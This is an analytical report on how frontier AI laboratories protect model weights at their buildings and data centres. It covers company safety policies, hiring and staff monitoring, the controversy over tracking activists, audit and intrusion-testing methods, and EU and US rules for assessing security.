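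Restricting access to servers used for inference may require only a little extra hardware. Suppose a centre has 1,000 servers, 5 percent of them fail each year, and technicians enter only once a quarter. About 12 or 13 servers would fail between visits, and with 20 spares the centre would have enough working machines about 98 percent of the time. It would therefore need 2 percent more hardware to limit maintenance to four visits a year. This estimate excludes failures of shared equipment, such as a pump or a network switch, which might need an urgent visit. The same rule would disrupt a large training run more, because thousands of processors work on one calculation and a single failure can interrupt all of them.

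RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and suggests starting detailed design and prototyping now. Its confidence therefore rests on analysis, not on experience with a working site. An earlier essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), whose authors had introduced RAND's security levels, also proposed small inference sites as a first step. In an emergency, these sites could house models that turned out after training to need stronger protection. The authors estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and wanted the government to own them.

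An inference centre protects only the copy of the weights inside it. The laboratory trained the model somewhere else, and may keep the weights there as a backup or to develop the next version. An attacker who can steal a copy from the training site does not have to get into the inference centre.

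## What laboratories disclose about their own sites

Outsiders have little information about how well laboratories guard their training sites. Laboratories promise in published policies to protect model weights, but most public information about their buildings comes from job advertisements, press reports and legal filings, which reveal more about offices than about data centres.

### Safety policies

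A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a laboratory will look for in its models and how it will respond if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven of the companies, including Amazon and xAI, commit to protecting model weights. The table summarises the passages on weight security that METR quotes from the policies of five of the largest companies.

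| Company | Attackers named | Measures | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states that do not single out the company | Threat modelling, industry security frameworks, audits | Independent validation and red-teaming |
| OpenAI | None | Headings such as access management, defence in depth and operational security | A heading on auditing and transparency |
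| Google DeepMind | Those that RAND's SL2 to SL4 should stop | Left open | Not mentioned |
| Meta | None | Access for a core research team, or for a few experts at the highest risk level | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access, encrypted weights, several layers of control | Red-teaming, by outsiders "where appropriate" |

None of these passages mentions a guard, a door lock or a camera, but METR shortened its quotations, so the full policies may mention them. The companies may also have such measures without disclosing them. In a part that METR cut, Anthropic lists physical security alongside encryption and access management as something it expects to use, but gives no details. Microsoft promises "strong perimeter and access control", but in computer security a perimeter is usually the edge of a network, so the phrase may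 not refer to physical security.

METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with a rewritten version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 2.2 covers employees in general but excludes the people a two-person rule is meant to restrain, namely those who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request it.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a commitment about buildings, though only indirectly. It recommends RAND's SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. SL2 includes guarded data centres and logged visits, and SL3 includes attempted break-ins by hired testers. But DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and expects the specific measures to change substantially, so it isn't committed to any particular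 lock or test. It also considers SL4 a step the whole field would have to take together.

OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk, even if it never releases the model. It had no such model when it wrote the version of this requirement that METR quotes, but in September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity. The safeguards for such a model have to cover the places where researchers build and test it, as well as the data centres that serve customers.

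Anthropic gives the most detail about outside checks. In version 2.2, it committed to plan for independent validation of its threat assessment, audits of a sample of its controls, and regular tests by red-teamers who had won recognition in competitions. Such competitions mostly test hacking, so a team chosen this way might never test physical entry. The findings go to Anthropic's management, and the passage does not require the company to publish them.

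#### What silence can mean

If a company doesn't mention guards, a reader can't tell whether it has none, a supplier employs them, or the company is withholding details that would help an attacker.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and staff. Companies may redact passages to protect their security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A redaction is more informative than an omission, because readers at least learn that something was withheld. However, because the law binds companies to whatever they publish, it also gives them a reason to keep commitments about physical security vague.

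A laboratory could disclose a good deal about its physical security without giving away details that would help an intruder, such as where its cameras are. It could state, for example, what class of attacker its buildings are meant to stop, when outside testers last tried to break in, whether they tried the site where it trains its models as well as the offices, and how many serious faults it has yet to fix.

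### Anthropic's job advertisements

Anthropic's recruitment pages contain more about its buildings than its policies do. Its advertisement for a *Security Technology Deployment Specialist*, online in April 2026, describes a job testing and installing access control, intercoms, video, visitor management and AI analytics at all the company's locations.

The recruit would test equipment and software before installing them, look for single points of failure, and connect each device to a health-monitoring system from its first day. Such a system can detect some faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, like a camera that has stopped sending a picture. The recruit would then hand the equipment over to separate teams for repairs and managing access rights. This division could make it harder for one person to change a door's settings and hide the change.

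The advertisement also asks for single sign-on, which lets staff use one company account for many programs. When somebody leaves, closing that account also ends their access to the cameras and door controls. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account might get into the cameras and door controls at once.

An advertisement shows what a company wants, which may differ from what it has. This one also lists eight security products, by brand, as Anthropic's own equipment. An attacker could look up known weaknesses in each product, but an insurer could not tell from the list whether the doors lock properly.

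The advertisement covers offices. In another, Anthropic sought someone to oversee security at new sites, ranging from standard offices to "specialized facilities requiring high security complexity", but did not explain what those facilities were for. A third Anthropic job involves working with independent assessors to earn security certifications, so the company seeks outside checks. However, a certificate is useful evidence about a building only if its scope includes that building.

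### Who controls a rented site

A laboratory that runs its models in someone else's data centre may not control the building. Contracts differ, but they usually divide responsibility as follows.

| | Laboratory's own office | Rented hall | Cloud provider's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | The laboratory and its guards | The operator for the building, the laboratory for its cage, often with a spare key at the front desk | The provider |
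| Who sees the footage? | The laboratory | The operator, and the laboratory if it has cameras in its cage | The provider |
| Who answers the alarm? | Guards, often from a contractor | The operator's guards | The provider's guards |

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of Anthropic's cloud providers, says in a published overview of its data-centre controls that it admits only approved people, films the entrances to server rooms, and runs its own security operations centres, which assess alarms and send responders. AWS has told customers that they cannot tour its data centres because each building serves many customers, and has referred them to its auditors' reports. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated better access.

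A laboratory may use a data centre that other companies built and run. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle leases it and runs the computers, and OpenAI uses them. Whether OpenAI could keep a promise about the guards there would depend on its contract with Oracle and on Oracle's contract with Crusoe.

A tenant may also hear about an intrusion late. In RAND's Chicago example, robbers overpowered a guard and took servers from a site run by CI Host, which housed its customers' equipment. Customers who lost servers in the 2007 robbery told the technology news site The Register that CI Host took several days to admit it had happened. If the stolen equipment had included a laboratory's encrypted drive with model weights, the laboratory would have lost several days for checking whether the key was safe.

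Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had one clause on rented sites. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same security criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. This document could include the answers to all three questions in the table, but the clause did not require Anthropic to show it to anyone outside the company.

### An estimate from May 2025

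Laboratories do not publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on informed guesses. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some others were much lower.

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the task force that later drafted the SL5 standard, so she was in regular contact with security staff at the laboratories and probably knew more than most outsiders. She presented the figure as her own estimate and did not name the companies or describe a test. Her task force exists to prepare laboratories for SL5, which gives her a reason to stress how far they still have to go. The estimate is about eighteen months old, and security may have improved since.

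If she was right, most laboratories had office security and guarded data centres but had not finished implementing the measures RAND recommends against insiders and organised criminals. She did not give separate estimates for buildings and software.

Thiergart added that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected laboratories to increasingly confine the weights to data centres. The guards and vestibules at a data centre do not protect a copy on a laptop that its owner carries elsewhere, so an assessor would need a list of every copy of the weights before deciding which buildings to inspect.

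One of her proposals was to give laboratories cheaper power if they reached a certain security level. This would give them a reason to spend more on security, but also to overstate their level, so a government would need somebody independent to check it.

### Recruits from intelligence agencies

Some laboratories have hired former intelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, published on 24 November, that relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

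OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to the investigation. Aristedes Mahairas, its global head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. The company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

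OpenAI hired Mahairas more than a year before staff found a recorder in one of its conference rooms, so it did not hire him in response to the discovery. Separate areas could make it harder to plant a recorder, but only if the doors keep out people who are not allowed in.

Meta has gone further in separating people by giving its Superintelligence Lab a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The passage METR quotes from Meta's policy mentions limits on access but not a building, so a measure's absence from such a policy is weak evidence that the laboratory doesn't use it.

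Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt. In a filing with the US financial regulator before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic reported that people had applied for jobs under false identities. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

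The filing is better evidence than an advertisement, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. But companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Constantin also does not give the number of false applicants.

Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit employees, but they no longer have their agencies' powers. Thiergart pointed out that many technical staff at AI laboratories are not US citizens, that government security clearances take too long for the industry, and that dividing information as strictly as agencies do would slow research too much. She also did not expect many engineers to agree to move to a remote site. A laboratory that can't vet people as thoroughly as an agency has more reason to monitor them after it hires them.

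### Monitoring staff

*Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* advertises a post at Anthropic that combines technical analysis with sensitive interviews. An investigator with access to badge records, video and computer logs could use them to identify someone selling secrets, but also someone who complained to a regulator or organised colleagues. Copying documents to report a safety problem may leave the same traces as copying them for a competitor.

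Several laws limit how laboratories monitor their employees. California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. US labour law generally prohibits employers from spying on union activity, and California's privacy law lets employees ask what personal data a large company holds about them. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for monitoring and sets stricter conditions for fingerprints and face scans used to identify people. Anthropic's advertisement for a deployment specialist lists knowledge of the GDPR as an advantage.

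Video exposed the false badge scans at Google and helped OpenAI investigate the recorder, so the case for some monitoring is strong. A laboratory can reduce the risk of abuse by restricting who may search the records. For instance, it could require a written reason and approval from someone outside the security team for each search by name, and keep a log of these searches that the investigator cannot edit.

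### The dispute over activists

Anthropic's security staff also watch people outside the company. In September 2026 the left-leaning US magazine The American Prospect published an investigation by Daniel Boguslaw, who argued that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists opposed to rapid AI development. He called its approach "pre-crime", a science-fiction term for policing people before they commit an offence.

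#### The advertisement and the interview

Part of his evidence is an August advertisement for a specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats to the company, including terrorism, crime and activism. Anthropic's advertisement for a related post, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, was online in June and lists almost the same threats.

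The June advertisement confirms that Anthropic wanted its security staff to track activism, but it does not mention predicting crimes. The job covers threats to the organisation as a whole and informs decisions such as where staff should work and travel, while a separate team assesses individuals who may be dangerous.

Boguslaw also quotes a 2025 podcast interview with Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's global security operations centre. Ellison described a trip on which Samdesk, which sells alerts about events, gave his team an hour's warning that a protest would start early. The team changed an executive's route and took him into his hotel through a service entrance. In this example Anthropic avoided a protest without interfering with it, but another security manager said in the interview that the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" work on threats.

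Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw before publication. Afterwards it rejected the article's headline and framing, according to *Anthropic nella bufera*, an Italian report by TecnoAndroid. The company denied building, or ever claiming to build, a predictive system to monitor activists. It described the work as normal physical security for employees, and activism as one of many kinds of risk a security team follows. It did not dispute the wording of the advertisement.

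The denial is more consistent with the June advertisement than with the manager's remarks. He may have meant only that guards should learn of a threat before someone carries it out, which is a reasonable aim after the attacks of April 2026. Still, the company's advertisements group activism with terrorism, so activists are likely to ask what it records about them. The list could also cover picketing by the company's own contract guards.

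#### The report to police

In a separate incident, a user of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its internal policy, according to a San Francisco Standard article that Boguslaw cites. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking, and the police did not arrest him.

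Clubic's French report *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* dates the message to 14 August 2026 and the call to police to five days later. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates the call to the previous year. If Clubic is right, the delay suggests that Anthropic either spent several days assessing the message or did not expect an immediate attack.

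The case is weak evidence that Anthropic tracks activists, because Boguslaw describes the man as a frustrated user. Withholding the messages protected the user's privacy in one respect, but the police then had to judge a possible death threat from the company's summary. The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, allows communications providers to disclose messages voluntarily when they believe in good faith that somebody's life is in danger. It is less clear how far the law covers conversations with a chatbot.

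Eric Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, partly sympathised with the company in an interview with the Standard, Common Dreams reports. A company that doesn't report someone could face significant liability if that person then commits a crime. But Goldman expected AI companies to report more people as the companies became more unpopular, including some people the police should not be investigating.

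Even a security team that judges most people correctly is likely to flag many more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 people post hostile messages about a laboratory and two of them would attack it. If the team correctly flags 90 percent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag about 100 harmless people and, on average, fewer than two dangerous ones. Reporting everyone flagged would send police to dozens of innocent people for each real threat.

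Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it follows concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". Several of the people it reported to police were already in that process. Early tracking may have helped, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless people Anthropic was also tracking.

A laboratory that knows the time and place of a protest can steer an executive around it without recording who attends. A file on a named person is easier to justify after that person has made a threat or tried to enter a building. An outside reviewer could check whether a laboratory keeps to this distinction by sampling its files and counting how many record a threat and how many record only an opinion.

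## How physical security is assessed today

Sampling is an ordinary method of assessment that works for buildings as well as for a laboratory's files on activists. Other methods range from reading the laboratory's rules to trying to break in. The methods differ mainly in how much the assessor has to rely on what the laboratory tells her.

### From reading a rule to trying the door

Suppose a laboratory has a rule that when somebody leaves the company, their badge stops working the same day.

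In a document review, the assessor reads a security rule and asks who carries it out. She may find that the rule covers employees but not contractors, though she cannot tell whether anyone follows it.

In a certification audit, an auditor compares the laboratory's practice with a published standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. She interviews the person who manages the badges and asks for evidence, such as the record for an employee who left last week. A certificate shows that a trained outsider found the system in order. But the laboratory normally pays for the audit, and it knows the date weeks in advance, so it has time to fix lapses before the auditor arrives.

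A site walk-through is better at finding things that are missing from the paperwork, such as a side door that isn't on the floor plan or a whiteboard that people can read from the street. But the assessor sees the site on only one day, usually with a member of staff beside her.

An assessor can also sample the badge and camera records. If 120 people left last year and six of their badges still work, a random sample of 25 leavers has about a 76 percent chance of including at least one of the six. Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. If a log of 50,000 entries contains three false ones, like those for Linwei Ding at Google, a random sample of 200 has only about a 1.2 percent chance of including any. Even if the sample included one, the entry would look normal until she compared it with the video.

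Because these records are electronic, a computer can often check all of them. It can compare the full list of leavers with the full list of working badges, or every badge entry with the location of the owner's laptop. The assessor can then spend her time on work that is harder to automate, such as finding out why a manager let a leaver keep his badge.

In a device test, an assessor might hold a former employee's badge to the server-room reader, which should reject it and log the attempt. The result is direct evidence of how that one reader worked on that day, and it doesn't depend on anyone's account.

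An authorised intrusion test examines how the security measures work together. Testers might find that the badge reader works but that a receptionist gives temporary badges to anyone who claims to have forgotten theirs. Getting in proves that a weakness exists, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on how hard the testers tried. Two testers working for three weeks put in six person-weeks. The crime syndicate RAND describes has ten professionals working for several months, which is about 170 person-weeks if they work for four months. A failed attempt by the two testers is therefore weak evidence that the building would stop the syndicate.

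Testers also need permission from whoever controls the building. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from the security company Coalfire to try to enter courthouses. Sheriff's deputies arrested them inside the Dallas County courthouse, and the county disputed the state's authority to approve a break-in at a county-owned building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Similarly, a laboratory that rents a data hall cannot authorise a break-in at someone else's building.

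Between visits, continuous monitoring software can check every night that nobody who has left the laboratory still has a working badge and that every camera is sending a picture. The software covers only the systems connected to it, and the laboratory usually runs it. An outsider who receives the results still needs an occasional device test to confirm them.

### How a true certificate can miss the room

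An assessment can use all of these methods well and still leave out a room where model weights are kept. Suppose a laboratory has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its head office but keeps a copy of its weights in a rented cage in a data hall. The hall's operator has a clean SOC 2 report. The certificate and the report may both leave out the cage.

| What protects the weights | Laboratory's certificate | Operator's report |
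|---|---|---|
| Hall's outer doors and guards | Left to the operator | Tested |
| Lock on the cage | Outside the scope | Left to the customer |
| List of people who may open the cage | Outside the scope | Left to the customer |
| Camera inside the cage | Outside the scope | Left to the customer |

Both documents are accurate, but nobody has examined the cage. The laboratory treats the hall as an inherited control, and the operator treats the cage as the customer's responsibility. An insurer who saw only the two front pages might assume that everything had been checked.

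Another gap can arise when the audit predates the laboratory's move. If the operator's report covers 2025 and the laboratory moved in during March 2026, the auditor never saw the hall as it is now. The operator may since have changed its guards or knocked through a wall to make room for more servers.

An audit can also miss a room because one certificate covers many sites. If the sites are similar, the usual rules let the auditor visit only a sample, starting with about the square root of the total. For 25 sites, that means five visits at first and about three in each of the next two years. Even if the auditor never visits the same site twice, 14 of the 25 will not be visited during the certificate's three years. The auditor should include sites with unusual risks, but may depend on the laboratory to identify the ones that hold model weights.

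An assessor can avoid these gaps by starting from the weights rather than the certificates. She can list every place that holds a copy, then ask who last examined the lock, the guards, the access list and the cameras there, and when. If nobody can answer for one of them, she has found a gap without needing a site visit.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The duty applies, where appropriate, throughout the model's life, according to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, so it covers the sites where a company trains a model as well as those where it runs it for customers.

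The Act doesn't specify what counts as adequate. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives one interpretation. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

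Appendix 4 of the Code's safety and security chapter lists the security measures, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. The following measures most directly concern buildings and the people in them.

| Point | Measure | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(1) | A register of every device and location where the company stores weights | Unreleased weights only |
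| 4.2(6) | Access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces only for staff who need it; regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices | Unreleased weights only; no set interval |
| 4.4(1) | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to the weights | Unreleased weights only |
| 4.5(1) | Regular security reviews by independent outsiders | Only "if internal expertise is inadequate" |
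| 4.5(2) | Frequent red-teaming to test network and physical access | "As appropriate" to the risk |
| 4.5(4) | Periodic tests of staff integrity | No set interval |

The register would give an assessor the list of copies she needs. Point 4.5(2) is also unusual in covering the network and the building in the same sentence, so a signatory that tests only its network has done only part of what the point describes.

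Other parts are weaker than they appear. Point 4.2(6) is meant to keep unauthorised people away from systems that hold weights. The conference room where OpenAI found a recorder probably held no such systems, so the company could have followed this point without sweeping that room. Appendix 4 also calls for network intrusion detection across all networks and devices and a team to respond to its alerts, but it does not mention door alarms, cameras or guards.

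The condition on outside reviews matters most. A company needs outside reviews of the security of its model weights only if its own experts are not good enough, and it makes that judgment itself. A large laboratory with a well-staffed security department can easily conclude that its experts are good enough. The same chapter is much stricter about testing what models can do. A company must bring in independent evaluators for those tests unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

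As under ISO/IEC 27001, each signatory chooses which attackers it intends to stop, and it names them, including outsiders and insiders, in a Security Goal. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible because a company with one data centre and a company with thirty need different arrangements.

ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, written for security managers, says the chapter covers physical security and insider risk as well as cybersecurity. That is correct, although most of the detail in Appendix 4 is about computers.

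### What the European Commission can ask for, and where it can go

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

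*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand any documents it needs to assess whether a provider complies. It could ask for floor plans, guard contracts, a register of model weights or the report of the last break-in test. The provider risks a fine if its answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading, so they are more reliable than statements in a company's policy, but this is still a form of document review.

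Under *Article 92*, the European Commission may also evaluate a model if the information it receives is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through programming interfaces, other technical means and source code, but the article does not mention premises. An evaluator with this access could learn a great deal about how a model behaves, but not whether its servers are physically secure.

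The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Some employees can enter a server hall, so a lawyer could argue that an evaluator may do so too. But the surrounding text concerns processing speed, source code and the state of the system while somebody uses the model, which weakens that argument. Even if the argument succeeded, a laboratory that rents its servers could not give evaluators access to a building that belongs to another company.

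The same regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops a company from seeing which questions an evaluator asks. It also creates a difficulty for the company's security team, which normally tries to record all access to the weights. A log held by a third party might satisfy both the Commission and the security team.

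#### Inspections on site

The AI Office can enter buildings, but for a different purpose. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that amendments in July 2026 gave the office powers to carry out on-site inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the office's officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the office must apply for it.

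These inspections concern AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises, including those whose provider also built the underlying model. The duty to protect a model's physical infrastructure is in a separate part of the Act, with its own enforcement powers. The inspected premises must also be in the EU, so an inspector investigating a laboratory's chatbot could enter its office in Dublin but has no right under this article to enter a headquarters in San Francisco or a data centre in Texas.

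#### The first information requests

The European Commission used its new investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within the first month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late because Borak had already reported them.

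According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests about security went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests about copyright and training data went to about twenty. These figures fit Borak's total better than Mondaq's claim that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and Krone's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also lists Google.

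The Commission's security requests asked the leading laboratories how they protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", according to Mondaq's summary. The requests also covered outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release.

Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October and that the requests did not imply that any company had broken the law. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also describes them as requests for information, not findings. Replies can show that a laboratory has considered door security, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to describe its doors accurately. But like every document review, they can miss faults the laboratory doesn't know about. A laboratory that is unaware of a dead sensor can honestly report that the door has an alarm.

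The Commission's capacity is another constraint. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of its security chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and hire more technical experts, by which they meant people who understand frontier models. Checking buildings would require staff or contractors with a different background.

### American laws and the White House accord

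The main American instruments rely on company documents and audits to assess security, so they cover a building only if the company has written about it or an auditor decides to inspect it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but not to have outsiders audit the security practices in it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so the theft of a drive containing weights would not fall into that category by itself.

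New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 referred to "administrative, technical, and physical" protections for frontier models, which would have clearly covered buildings. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These could be a much stronger check than a published framework, but their value for physical security will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, and that framework doesn't cover guards or locks, she can complete the audit without visiting a site. California's 2026 auditing laws have the same limitation, because even good rules about who may act as an auditor do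 not by themselves require an audit to cover server halls.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it means for buildings | Check by outsiders |
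|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adequate protection of physical infrastructure | Commission can demand information and fine |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Restricted access, inspections, red-teaming | Security reviews only if in-house expertise is inadequate |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Whatever the company's framework promises | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California | State oversight office |
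| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Depends on the audit's scope | Annual independent audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the auditor's scope | External auditor |

A company could benefit from combining these duties. It could describe its building security measures in the framework that California requires and have the auditor for Illinois examine them. It could then show the same outside opinion to customers, insurers and regulators in Brussels.

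### A proposal for auditing frontier laboratories

The most detailed plan for outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is still a proposal. It calls for independent experts to use confidential information to verify what laboratories claim about safety and security. It argues that public disclosure is not enough because many details should stay secret and take expertise to interpret. Not all of the paper's 48 authors endorse every claim. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

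The audits would cover four kinds of risk: information security, including the theft of a model; deliberate misuse; unintended behaviour by AI systems; and social harms such as addiction. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a whole company and not just its products, because risks arise from the combination of software, computing hardware and the way people manage both. The same reasoning applies to the room around the hardware, although the paper's executive summary doesn't mention locks, guards or cameras.

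The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an outsider can be in an audit's findings. The last column of the table, which applies the levels to a server-room door, is an illustration that does not come from the paper.

| Level | What the paper proposes | What it could mean for a door |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI | The auditor reads alarm records that the company has selected |
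| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word; a near-term goal for the leading developers | The auditor chooses the records, interviews guards and visits the room |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider view of the company; not yet feasible | The auditor tests any door at any time, without warning |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | The auditor also establishes that there is no second room |

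Physical security doesn't fit this scale neatly. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for now and call for research to develop them. But opening a door without warning needs no new research, so an auditor could get unusually strong evidence about a particular room today if the laboratory let her in. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the company could show her a well-guarded room while keeping another copy of the weights at a site she doesn't know about, and no number of tests in that room would reveal the other copy.

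The proposal's approach to keeping findings current is especially useful for buildings. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management periodically, return after major changes or serious incidents, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

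A new guard contractor or a move to another hall could trigger a new visit to the building. Findings about guards may soon be out of date even without such a change. Turnover among California's guards was 91.6 percent in 2024, and at that annual rate, a team that passed a test could lose as many as 46 percent of its tested guards within six months.

Independence is a problem for any audit that the laboratory pays for. The paper suggests disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, imposing waiting periods on people who move between laboratories and audit firms, and creating a body to audit the auditors. The EU's new regulation takes a modest step in this direction by requiring the Commission, before it appoints an expert, to consider the expert's contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Code has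 no comparable rule for the people a laboratory hires to test its physical security.

The paper also calls for audit firms to have expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and allows them to subcontract what they lack. A firm of AI specialists could therefore hire people who test building security for banks or power stations. Otherwise, it might assign the physical security part of the audit to an encryption expert with no experience of testing alarms.

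### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators a more permanent presence. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories host embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Neither company is known to have given these evaluators any responsibility for physical security. Someone who comes into the office every day would notice a side door that is always propped open, which an annual auditor might miss. But an evaluator hired to study models has no reason to test the alarm on that door and may have no right to enter the data centre. A written remit would have to make such tests part of her job and give her access to the data centre. It would also have to let her report her findings to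 someone outside the company, because a report that goes only to the security chief is no more independent than an internal one.

### Assessments that have already taken place

Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which are issued by outside assessors. A SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public knows that an audit took place but not which rooms it covered or which tests failed.

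No frontier laboratory is known to have published the results of a test break-in at a site that holds its weights. Some may have commissioned such tests and kept the results private. The best-documented check of a room at a frontier laboratory is still the routine sweep in which OpenAI's own staff found the recorder.

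## Whether physical and digital security should be assessed together

The EU's Code of Practice mentions network access and physical access in one sentence about red-teaming, but a signatory could comply by hiring a separate firm to test each. In a joint assessment, the two groups of testers would plan together, share findings and follow a simulated attack from the building into the network, or from the network into the building.

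### The argument

The case for joint assessment has four steps:

1. An attacker takes the easiest route to what he wants.
2. Some routes cross between the building and the network.
3. An assessor who examines only one side takes the other side's security as given.
4. Nobody therefore tests the crossings, and one of them may be the easiest route.

Attackers often don't know which route is easiest and use the one they know best. A laboratory can't predict which route that will be, so it still has reason to look for every weak route.

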